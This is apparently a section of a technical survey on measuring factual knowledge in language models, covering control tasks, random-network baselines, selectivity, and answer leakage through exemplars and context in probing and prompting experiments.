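OptiPrompt's gain on the hard facts is the best evidence in these results that tuning can bring out stored information. About 3 points of the 8.7-point gain come from five relations on which the hand-written prompts scored below 2%. One is citizenship, where LAMA's template does not lead BERT to name a country. OptiPrompt raised the score on the hard citizenship facts from 0.0% to 39.0%. Tuning on other facts could produce a prompt that leads BERT to name a country, but the three control models had answered incorrectly for all of these people, so BERT probably supplied the information about which country. Some of that information may have been only an association between names and countries.

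Asked where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked, BERT answered London with the LPAQA prompt and Copenhagen with AutoPrompt. With OptiPrompt it answered Oslo, which is correct. London is the most common answer in the tuning facts. A prompt that had learned only which answer is most common would not produce Oslo, but a model that recognised the name as Norwegian might.

Zhong and colleagues warn that, despite their controls, the hard facts may still be predictable from the tuning facts, since a better classifier might find patterns that theirs missed. They also note that one can't tell from the split how a model reached a given answer. It might have used the most common answer, a pattern linking name tokens to answers, word associations from its original training, or information about that particular subject.

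The random networks also help compare models. On a reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with BERT-base and 52.7% with BERT-large, but 19.9% and 19.3% with random versions of the two. The larger model's lead therefore doesn't seem to come from learning more from the tuning facts, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that BERT-large may have stored 1–2% more of LAMA's facts. For ALBERT, a similar model, training the whole network instead of a prompt raised the score from 44.6% to 52.8%. It also raised a random ALBERT's score from 16.9% to 21.1%, so about half of the improvement could be due to learning from the tuning facts.

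### Patterns that a random network cannot learn

A trained model can combine the tuning facts with what it already stores about a subject, which a random network cannot do. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied this with invented relations. They took a real relation, such as a place's continent, and gave each answer a random label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then fine-tuned 11 open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on statements linking some places to their labels, without mentioning continents, and asked for the labels of other places. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" should give Munich the same label if it uses the continent.

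No model could have stored the label for Munich, so a correct answer comes from combining a stored fact about Munich with a pattern in the training facts. Success varied widely across the 70 relations. It depended mainly on how accurately a simple linear classifier could predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. Within each model, success had a correlation of 0.87–0.92 with the classifier's accuracy, compared with 0.63–0.74 for the model's own accuracy on the original relation.

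Mehri and Schütze gave every answer equal weight, which removes the advantage of always choosing the most common label. They also found that 21.5% of the models' wrong labels were among the linear classifier's three highest-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% after they shuffled each model's wrong labels among its subjects. Shuffling preserves a model's preference for certain labels, so that preference alone cannot explain the difference.

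Tuned prompts may work in a similar way with real relations, although Mehri and Schütze trained whole models. Suppose BERT has stored that a person wrote for French newspapers, but not the person's native language. Tuning a prompt on facts about other people could make it draw on this kind of information, and BERT would correctly answer French. In the easy and hard split, this fact would probably count as hard, because the random networks have no information about the newspapers. A correct answer to a hard question may therefore show only that the model has stored something about the subject, not that it has stored the fact itself.

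### Fine-tuned models and trained classifiers

The assumption that Zhong and colleagues tested still appears in recent work. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts they already knew and 8,000 they did not, then tested them on other facts they knew before fine-tuning. Qwen 2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues say that models are unlikely to generalize from one fact to another, because facts such as a state's capital or the language of a written work are isolated from each other.

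In Zhong and colleagues' controls, this held for capitals but not for languages. On a fully random network, OptiPrompt correctly answered 46.4% of LAMA's questions about the language of a work, all of them by giving the most common answer. Kaplan and colleagues used a different set of questions, so their rate may be lower. But if a fine-tuned model can answer some questions from patterns after losing the facts, the 15-point drop understates how much it forgot.

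Withholding some new facts from training is a more direct check. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses 800 pairs of terms and identifiers from an ontology, a structured vocabulary. The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to Llama-3.1-8B, on 400 pairs and withheld the other 400 to see whether learning carried over. If the model starts to get the withheld identifiers right, it has either learned a pattern or become better at retrieving pairs it had already stored. Training a random network on the same 400 pairs would help distinguish between these explanations.

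In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to judge from a model's internal state whether an answer is correct, and compared it with measures based on the model's output probabilities. They measured knowledge by how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the classifier detected on average 40% more knowledge than those measures. This result would mean less if the classifier had learned about the answers from its own training questions, which they tried to prevent when they chose their data.

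They therefore kept four relations whose answers they considered hard to guess: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. They excluded relations such as capital and language, which have fewer possible answers. They also removed questions that contained the reference answer, as well as training questions that appeared in the test. For the spouse relation, they made sure that no one who was the subject of a training question was an answer in the test, since learning who someone's husband is also reveals who his wife is.

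These precautions would remove the Chevrolet Impala, but some name cues remain. One test question, which asks which company produces the Volvo B58, passed the filter because its reference answer is "Volvo Buses", although "Volvo" also counts as correct. The question is not trivial, because BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B assigned "BMW" a much higher probability than "Volvo". The classifier ranked both Volvo answers first. It may have read a stored fact about the bus from Gemma's internal state, or learned from other manufacturer questions to favour a company whose name appears in the question.

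## Control tasks with random labels

The linear classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on Gemma's internal states is a probing classifier, a small model that learns to predict some property from the internal states of a larger model, which stays fixed. For each training example, the experimenter records the list of numbers h that the larger model computes at some layer and pairs it with the correct label. A linear classifier scores every label by computing Ah + b, where A is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets, and picks the label with the highest score. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more hidden layers and can learn more complicated rules.

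A classifier may be accurate on new examples because the network holds the property in a form that is easy to read, or because the classifier learned the task from its training labels and used the internal states only to tell inputs apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the states preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from them.

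### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang's control task repeats the probing task with labels that the network cannot have learned. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and part-of-speech tagging, in which each word of a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. They built the control in three steps:

1. List the word types in the corpus, meaning its distinct words.
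2. Draw one tag at random for each type, independently of the others, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in training and test sentences alike, whatever the context.

If "dog" draws the adverb tag, it is an adverb everywhere. The classifier can learn this only by recognising the word and memorising its label, so the highest accuracy it can expect is

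ceiling = c + (1 − c)m

where c is the share of test words whose type occurred in training, and m is the accuracy of the best blind guess. If c is 95% and m is 13%, the ceiling is about 96%.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang report these results for ELMo's first layer:

| Classifier | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
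| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with restricted weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear classifier and the large MLP tag words equally well, but the MLP can also memorise almost all of the random labels. Its 97.3% tagging accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random labels.

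Accuracy on random labels measures how easily the classifier could have memorised, not how many of its correct answers on the real task came from memorising. It therefore shouldn't be used as the guess rate in a correction for guessing. Most words have one usual tag, so a classifier that memorised those tags could do well on the real task whatever it scored on the random one.

Selectivity can also distinguish networks on which classifiers reach nearly the same accuracy. A linear classifier identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers, but its selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that the classifier relied less on recognising words in the trained layer, and so must have used something that ELMo had learned.

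### Whether the control isolates the classifier

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the classifier itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with GPT-2. They replaced the classifier with a prefix, a set of tuned vectors that steers GPT-2 itself to output the tag. They then compared the prefix with two ordinary classifiers, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random parameters:

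| Method | Real tags, trained | Random labels, trained | Real tags, random network | Random labels, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The two controls give conflicting results for the prefix. It has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 40.8 for the linear classifier. But on the random network it is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little by itself. Li and colleagues reject the control task's result. If accuracy on random labels depended only on the classifier's ability to learn, randomising GPT-2 should not have changed it, but it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%.

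One reply is that GPT-2 cannot contain the random labels, so the prefix must still have learned them from its training examples. GPT-2's own training made this possible, for example by producing states in which words are easy to tell apart. On this view, selectivity is a property of the classifier and the network together, as Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers already implied. The prefix's 74.48% accuracy on random labels then shows that a tuned prefix can memorise labels for a large vocabulary, and some of its 94.28% accuracy on real tags could come from such memorisation.

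The random network may also be a poor test of how much a prefix can learn. Li and colleagues suggest that a prefix acts through the network's own layers, so noise in those layers hinders its training. A low score there can therefore reflect the random layers rather than the prefix's capacity to learn. Their objection still holds for comparisons between networks, because a network can have lower selectivity just by making words easier to recognise.

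*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. Li and colleagues got conflicting results for the prefix, which shows that the choice of control can matter in practice.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question behind both controls. They call the choice between "the network encodes it" and "the classifier learned it" a false dichotomy. For them, probing estimates the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

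I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. The best classifier gives the tightest estimate of the information R contains about T, so nobody should weaken it on purpose. Subtracting the information in a control function c(R), for example one that keeps only the word's identity, puts the estimate in context, and the difference is called the gain. For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain over word identity was positive in only five of 11 languages.

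This definition does not work for facts. Leaving aside people who share a name, a name determines a birthplace, so any network that keeps names distinct contains all the information about everyone's birthplace, even if it has never been trained. The gain over the name's identity is therefore zero for every such network. To tell a stored fact from an unstored one, an experimenter has to measure how easily a limited classifier can extract it from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction.

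### Why random labels work badly for facts

Many words share a part of speech, and context helps determine which part of speech a word has. A person's birthplace is more like a label in the control task, because it is a nearly arbitrary label attached to a name and stays the same in every sentence. Random labels can show different things depending on whether the same people appear in the classifier's training and test data.

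Suppose an experimenter writes five sentences about each of 1,000 people, then trains a classifier on three of each person's sentences and tests it on the other two. A large classifier can memorise a random birthplace for Dante, such as Lyon, as well as the real one, Florence. It may score 98% on both tasks, giving a selectivity of zero, whether or not the language model has stored any birthplaces. A smaller classifier might learn the real labels more easily than the random ones, but that difference could also come from regularities in the names.

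Low selectivity is weak evidence that a network lacks information about a property. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found negative selectivity throughout training for two properties of sentence structure. Those properties depend on context, whereas the random labels depended only on the word, and the word was easier to read from the network's states.

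When nobody in the test data appears in training, c is zero in the formula for the ceiling, so the classifier can do no better on random labels than the best blind guess. If the random labels have the same frequencies as the real ones, that guess is the majority answer. Selectivity is then accuracy minus the majority-answer baseline, so the extra classifier adds no information.

Wang and colleagues ran into an extreme version of this problem when they predicted statistics of word sequences absent from training. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The control classifier's R² was negative, so subtracting it from the real classifier's score gave a selectivity higher than that score.

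*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains classifiers to sort the internal states of 13 models into three classes, according to the evidence the model has been given. Accuracy was 69–91% with real labels and averaged 33.2%, almost exactly chance, after a plain shuffle of the labels. This is a useful check that no test answers leaked into training. But the shuffle breaks every link between inputs and labels, including any shortcut, so a classifier that relied entirely on a shortcut would also pass.

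Testing a classifier on unseen items rules out memorising those items. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses this argument for classifiers that count the letters in words. They stayed above 80% accurate in most layers on words absent from training. But when the items are people, a classifier can learn from the names Jean and Jacques what to predict for Jean-Pierre.

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a random-label control for part-of-speech tagging in six languages but found no obvious way to extend it to names of people and places, because these often span several words. For names, they instead compared each model with a randomly re-initialised copy.

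### Controls for people the classifier has not seen

An invented example shows which controls still help. A classifier predicts whether a person's native language is French or Italian. The test has 100 people, none of them in the training data. Fifty have French-sounding names, of whom 40 speak French and 10 Italian. The other 50 have Italian-sounding names, of whom 40 speak Italian and 10 French. The classifier gets 90 people right.

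Shuffling the labels among all 100 people gives a control accuracy of about 50% and a selectivity of 40 points. A classifier that used only the names would have scored 80%, for a selectivity of 30 points, so this control cannot separate name cues from stored facts.

If the experimenter shuffles the labels only among people with similar-sounding names, 40 of the 50 people with French-sounding names still have the label "French", but which 40 is now random. A classifier trained on data shuffled the same way learns that French-sounding names usually go with French. It scores 80%, so the real classifier's advantage shrinks to 10 points. With a guess rate of 80%, the correction for guessing gives k = 0.10 / 0.20 = 50%, compared with 80% when the guess rate is 50%. The raw counts support this estimate. Only 80 people have names that fit their language, so at least 10 of the classifier's 90 correct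 answers must be about the 20 people whose names don't.

The grouping has to match the cue. If all European names form one group, the shuffle removes the difference between French and Italian names, and the control scores too low. If every person is a separate group, the shuffle changes nothing, and the control is identical to the real task.

A classifier trained only on the spelling of names needs no groups. It scores at most about 80% here, unless the letters reveal more than the two styles do. It may underestimate what a language model can guess, since a model's training text also shows which names are common in which countries. Wang and colleagues used a comparable baseline when they tested whether internal states reveal whether an upcoming verb is singular or plural. A rule that looked only at the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always giving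 the more common answer.

An untrained network also has no stored facts for the classifier to use. Its random vectors still differ from one piece of a name to another, so the classifier can learn that "Jean" goes with French. But the classifier can't use similarity in meaning or origin between "Jean" and a name piece it didn't see in training. Its score would probably fall between 50% and 80%, depending on how often pieces of names recur.

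### Matching the control to a suspected shortcut

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, apply the idea of shuffling within groups to a different question. They had two models write out their reasoning on 25 tasks. They then copied the internal state from one point in the reasoning into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state by whether that answer was correct. They used a linear classifier to predict this label from the state. States from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a classifier could do well just by detecting where in the reasoning a state came from.

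They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen failed one. Chance is 0.5. Their two controls target position directly:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
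| Selectivity against the within-position shuffle | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Giving each position one random label tests how well the classifier could exploit position if position fully determined the label. The within-position shuffle keeps each position's true success rate, so it measures how much position actually helps, which is closer to a guess rate. Position helped only a little, and selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task.

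The control rules out only the shortcut that the experimenters suspected. Shuffling labels within a position also randomises which questions are marked as successes, so a classifier that recognised easy questions would beat the control too. For facts, the same design would shuffle labels within groups of similar names, and it would not rule out other cues, such as a person's profession.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) used a less specific control for geographic facts. They trained small models to predict coordinates, populations and shared borders from language models' internal states for the names of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories, in sentences such as "He lives in X". For the control, they randomly permuted the correct answers, retrained the small models, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

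Predicting whether two countries share a border was 81–87% accurate, against about 50% for the control, so selectivity was 0.30–0.37. For numeric answers they defined the probe error reduction:

PER = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

An MLP predicting city coordinates reached a PER of 0.67 with static vectors from Word2Vec, an older method, meaning that its error was a third of the control's. The PER was 0.59 with BERT-large and 0.42 with GPT-2. Predictions were still off by 2,500–5,000 km on average, which Liétard and colleagues describe as roughly the right continent.

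Permuting coordinates across the whole world also breaks the link between the style of a city's name and its location. A classifier that placed Polish-sounding names in Poland would beat this control without information about individual cities. Permuting coordinates only among cities in the same country would remove that advantage, but it would also discount knowledge of which country a city is in. Similarly, a classifier that had learned only which countries are islands would beat the border control's permuted labels, so a stricter permutation would keep each country's number of neighbours.

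### Reading facts from recent models

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) tests five models on facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, it fits a linear map from the model's internal state for the subject to the vector the model uses to output the answer's first token. No subject appears in both training and test data, so the map cannot memorise individuals. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, where a correct answer ranked first counts as 1, second as ½, and so on. For people, the score averaged 0.69 at the best layer.

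The score was already 0.44 at layer 0, where each token has only its fixed starting vector. Layer 0 is a stricter baseline than random labels because its score includes whatever can be guessed from the pieces of a name. It doesn't measure only guessing, however, since training shaped those vectors too, and static vectors alone matched BERT on LAMA. The gain from 0.44 to 0.69 could come from retrieving facts about the person or from combining the pieces of the name into a better guess about their origin.

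The paper repeats the test on T-REx, the collection behind LAMA's Wikidata questions. Accuracy was 53–55% for three models, compared with 14–18% for always giving the majority answer. But the paper kept only facts for which the correct first token was among the model's top three predictions. If a model makes some predictions from names, this selection favours people whose names fit the answer, and the majority-answer baseline does not adjust for that. Accuracy was highest for language spoken, which can often be guessed from a name, at 85–86%. For place of birth, it reached 30% and 35% with the two Llama models.

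A cleaner test in the same paper puts the random labels into the language model's training data instead of the classifier's. The researchers trained small one-layer models on invented facts about 4,096 subjects, assigning the answers at random for each relation. They then fitted a linear map on some subjects and tested it on others. With enough capacity, the map read the held-out answers almost perfectly. Those answers could not have been predicted from the other subjects, so the information must have come from the model. When the researchers fixed the subjects' vectors at random values during training, accuracy on the same test of those vectors fell to chance. This design works only when the experimenter controls what the model learns.

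Even here, a classifier shows that a fact can be read from a network, not that the network uses it to answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend reporting a control task, keeping the classifier simple and then intervening on the network. One such intervention, amnesic probing, removes the part of the internal state that lies along the classifier's direction w:

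h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The network then continues from h′, and the experimenter checks whether its answers change. If the network no longer gives Dante's birthplace correctly, it probably relied on the removed part of the state, unless the removal also damaged other information. If its answer stays the same, the network may still have used the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

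## Examples in the prompt that reveal the expected answers

A base model, which is trained only to continue text, may not answer a question. If asked for Jean Marais's native language, it might continue with another question. Experimenters therefore often put solved examples, called exemplars, before the test question. Unlike tuned prompts, exemplars need no training, but they add facts about other subjects to the test.

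Suppose the examples in a prompt give four people's native languages as French, French, Italian and French. They show the model that the answer is a single word (its format), that it is a language and not a country (its type), and that French is common (its frequency). If the question is about Marais, whose native language is French, they also contain the correct answer. Format and type clarify the question, but frequency and the answer itself can raise the score of a model that has stored nothing about Marais.

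### What ten exemplars added for BERT

Cao and colleagues put ten random examples of the same relation before each LAMA question. None of the examples contained the correct answer. BERT-large's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples turned 11.8% of the answers from wrong to right and 5.9% from right to wrong.

To find out what had improved, the researchers defined each relation's answer type as the narrowest Wikidata category that covered more than 80% of its correct answers. They then ranked the correct answer among candidates of that type only. The exemplars raised its rank for 33.1% of the questions, left it unchanged for 35.5% and lowered it for 31.5%. The mean reciprocal rank rose only from 0.491 to 0.494. So the exemplars helped BERT find the right type of answer, but hardly helped it choose among answers of that type. For the citizenship relation, accuracy rose by 43 points,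 and every newly correct answer replaced one of the wrong type.

Five relations (*named after*, citizenship, position held, religion and work location) account for about 5.1 points of the 5.9-point gain, while accuracy fell on 16 of the 41 relations. For *position held*, Cao and colleagues' method found the type "religious servant", because LAMA happens to include so many clergy. Nothing in a question about someone's position suggests a religious office, so exemplars of this type go beyond clarifying the question and reveal something about the test set.

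Examples in the prompt can also reveal that the answer is contained in the subject's name, as "Apple" is in "Apple Watch". Cao and colleagues noticed this with BERT in a few relations, such as *part of*.

### How often exemplars contain the answer

Suppose that French is the native language of 60% of the subjects, that ten other languages account for 4% each, and that an experimenter draws four exemplars at random. The probability that French appears at least once is

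1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974

Each of the other languages appears in the prompt with probability 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 0.15. Across all subjects, the correct answer is in the prompt about 64% of the time. A model that knew nothing and copied the answer of one exemplar at random would be right 37.6% of the time, the same as guessing in proportion to the answer prior. If it instead gave the most common answer among the four exemplars, it would be right about half the time. In a relation with 40 equally common answers, the correct answer would be in the prompt for only about 10% of the questions.

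Barring the correct answer from the exemplars, as Cao and colleagues did, does not fully solve the problem, because the rule itself depends on the correct answer. In this example, the exemplars for a French speaker never include French. For an Italian speaker, French makes up 62.5% of the remaining pool, so it appears with probability 1 − 0.375⁴, or 0.98. If French is missing from the prompt, the probability that it is the correct answer is therefore

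0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.02) = 0.987

If French does appear, the answer must be another language, and the guesser can also rule out any other languages shown. A guesser who used this rule would score about 65%, above the majority-answer baseline of 60%, without information about any subject.

Language models tend to repeat answers they have just been given, so barring the correct answer from the exemplars can also make a score too low. With Cao and colleagues' exemplars, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on manufacturers fell by 49.6 points, and 94% of the answers that changed from right to wrong were still companies. RoBERTa may have repeated companies from the exemplars, all of which were wrong under this rule. Experimenters can avoid both problems by drawing exemplars without regard to the correct answer, then scoring questions whose answer appeared in them separately from the rest.

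### Whether exemplars only clarify the question

An example in the prompt can legitimately help a model by showing what type of answer is expected, as better wording does. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, point out that "Who does Neuer play for?" has two good answers, Bayern Munich and Germany. Adding that Ronaldo plays for Portugal shows that the question is about national teams.

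Ten random exemplars raised BERT-large's accuracy in one test from 32.5% to 42.1%. Choosing exemplars whose subjects were similar to the test subject, according to BERT's representations, raised it to 44.8%. The gains were largest on ambiguous relations. Accuracy on the religion relation rose 70 points with five exemplars, partly because LAMA's template calls for an adjective ("Christian") while the reference answers are nouns ("Christianity"). Exemplars can show which form is expected without revealing the test subject's religion.

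But Adolphs and colleagues excluded only the test subject from the exemplars, and not other subjects with the same answer. Comparing their gains for BERT-large with those of Cao and colleagues suggests how much this matters:

| Relation | Adolphs and colleagues: five exemplars, correct answer allowed | Cao and colleagues: ten exemplars, correct answer barred |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | +70.0 points | +33.2 points |
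| Continent | +55.8 | +10.9 |
| Music genre | +54.5 | +4.6 |
| Instance of | +24.4 | +2.1 |
| Developer | −6.8 | −1.1 |
| Capital of | −8.6 | −6.8 |

Since "jazz" is the answer to most of LAMA's genre questions, five random exemplars almost always include it. Adolphs and colleagues found that the gain from exemplars on these questions grew from 12.8 points with one to 44.0 with three and 54.5 with five. Most of the gain disappeared when Cao and colleagues barred the correct answer from the exemplars. The full gain includes leaked answers, and the remaining gain comes from prompts that steer BERT away from jazz exactly when jazz is correct, so neither measures clarification alone.

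An exemplar is more likely to leak the answer when its subject is similar to the one being tested. With no exemplar, BERT-large completed "Rodmarton is a ____" with "farmer", although Rodmarton is an English village. After an exemplar about an airport, it gave "town" a probability of 16.9% and "village" 14.7%. After "Nantmor is a village", which contains the answer, it gave "village" 75.5%. Adolphs and colleagues take the airport result as proof that BERT knew what Rodmarton is. The airport exemplar did not leak the answer, but many English towns and villages have names ending in "-ton", so BERT may have guessed from the name.

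Exemplars lowered accuracy on the birth and death facts from Wikipedia. BERT-large fell from 16.1% to 11.5% on birthplaces and from 14.0% to 9.1% on places of death. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT had been guessing these places from people's names and that the exemplars disrupted the guesses. Accuracy would also fall if BERT repeated cities from the exemplars.

### Text that contains the answer

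A passage about the subject can reveal the answer more directly than an example can. When Cao and colleagues put a retrieved paragraph before each question, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 41.4%. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1% on the 45% of questions whose paragraph contained the correct answer, and fell from 25.4% to 23.3% on the rest.

Adding the paragraph still improved accuracy when the answer in it was hidden. BERT could correctly fill in the hidden word for 60% of the paragraphs that had contained the answer. On those questions, the paragraph raised accuracy from 39.6% to 60.8%, compared with a rise from 28.8% to 35.8% on the others. Cao and colleagues call this implicit leakage, because the rest of the paragraph gives enough evidence to work out the answer. BERT could also have filled some of the gaps from stored facts, and it was already more accurate without the paragraph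 on the questions where it could fill the gap.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, separate several kinds of added text in five open base models. They illustrate them with the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and record how each addition changes the score (logit) that a model gives to "Berlin" before it converts scores into probabilities:

| Sentence placed before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
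|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about France helps although it does not contain the answer, and the sentence about computers shows that extra text alone does not help. But the sentence about France supplies both the type of answer (a city) and the relation (being a capital), so the comparison can't separate their effects. A sentence such as "Mozart was born in Salzburg" would supply only the type. Kukreja and colleagues also found that some components of the models attend strongly to a city even when the sentence around it is not about capitals.

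Leaked answers probably matter most for obscure facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts whose text contradicted a memorised fact. Larger models tended to favour the memorised answer, as did models asked about more frequently mentioned subjects, although model families varied widely. A model with a weak memory of a subject is therefore more likely to take its answer from the prompt.

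### Repetition, order and calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured how often GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, repeats answers from the examples in its prompt. With four examples on LAMA, the 2.7-billion-parameter version repeated one of their answers in 50.2% of its predictions. The correct answer was among the examples' answers for only 24.7% of the questions, so at least a quarter of all its predictions were wrong repeats. Zhao and colleagues call this majority label bias, because in classification tasks the model favours the label that occurs most often in the examples.

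The model also showed a recency bias. It overused the answers of the first two exemplars by 8.5 and 8.3 points, and those of the last two by 14.3 and 16.1 points. When it classified film reviews as positive or negative, three positive exemplars followed by a negative one led it to answer "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Reordering the same four exemplars could move its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Researchers who probe for facts with a single order of exemplars can therefore mistake the effect of the order for a difference in knowledge.

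Their remedy, contextual calibration, keeps the exemplars in the prompt and follows them with a question without content, such as "N/A was born in". The resulting probabilities serve as a baseline. To correct the probabilities for the real question, the experimenter divides them by the baseline or subtracts the baseline from them. Subtraction worked better for tasks with open-ended answers. Xu and colleagues later used a similar subtraction of a prompt's preference, but without exemplars in the prompt.

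Calibration helped much more without exemplars than with them:

| Exemplars | GPT-3 2.7B, before | GPT-3 2.7B, after | GPT-3 175B, before | GPT-3 175B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 30.1% |
| 1 | 29.7% | 31.6% | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 4 | 35.8% | 37.4% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 63.8% | 63.6% |

Copying cannot account for most of GPT-3 175B's score. If the prompt contained the correct answer for about 25% of the questions, the model must have answered at least another 37% correctly without seeing the answer. It could still have guessed some of those from names, or learned from the examples which type of answer to give.

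The exemplars may still have been biasing the model even though calibration had little effect when they were included. Repeating a common answer is often right on LAMA, so removing a bias towards such answers can lose as many correct answers as it gains. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later variants, including one that replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, and notes that these methods can fail when they estimate the bias inaccurately.

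### Many exemplars and no question

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, use prompts that contain only pairs of subjects and answers, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model must infer that the numbers are birth years. Leaving out the question's wording avoids any hints it might contain. For example, "x is elected y" suggests an elected office, which rules out answers such as "professor".

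When the prompt doesn't state the relation, the exemplars have to identify it, which is harder than showing the type of answer. Given only Einstein's birth year as an exemplar, Llama2-7B answered the physicist Peter Grünberg's entry with 2007, the year he won a Nobel Prize. With four correct exemplars, it answered 1939, his birth year. When three of the four exemplars had wrong years, it answered 2007 again. When the prompt included the words "was born in", the model answered 1939 even if the exemplars were wrong or about invented people.

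Wu and colleagues studied this with a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years. As the list went on, Mistral-7B gave the correct years an average probability of about 85%. The researchers then altered 40 of the entries in two ways:

- **Unknown exemplars:** They used invented names and years. The model gave these years almost no probability, and the probabilities for the real laureates hardly changed.
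- **Incorrect exemplars:** They kept the real laureates but changed their birth years. The probabilities for other laureates fell sharply.

A model can learn the format, the type of answer and the usual range of years from a long list of laureates, but the near-zero probabilities for invented people show that this was not enough to predict a particular year. The same test would be less reassuring for native languages, because a model can often guess the answer by choosing the most common language in the list.

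For their main comparison, Wu and colleagues used 50 exemplars and had the model choose among 100 answers from the same relation, so every option had the right type. On 12 relations, averaged over four models, their method scored 78%, against 71% for hand-written prompts and 50% for prompts mined from text. When the models wrote their own answers, the scores were 61%, 45% and 32%. The method's lead over hand-written prompts was therefore 16 points when models wrote their own answers but 7 when they chose from the options, so more than half of the 16-point lead came from the type or format of the answers.

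The remaining 7 points could come from a clearer indication of the relation, but the model can also learn from 50 exemplars which answers are common. An answer that is correct for 10% of subjects appears among 50 random exemplars with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. In such a relation, a random choice among 100 options is right 1% of the time, but a model that always gives the most common answer would be right 10% of the time, so the majority-answer baseline is still necessary.

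Prompts without a question can also fail to elicit facts that a model has stored. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained small two-layer models on invented facts about 256 subjects, with eight types of fact for each. The wording of the training sentences indicated the type. The models answered well when the test used the same kind of wording, but scored almost zero when they saw only pairs of subjects and answers. After extra training on pairs for half the subjects, they also answered well about the other half, even though the extra training had not included those facts. The models had already stored the facts, but had not learned to infer the question from examples.

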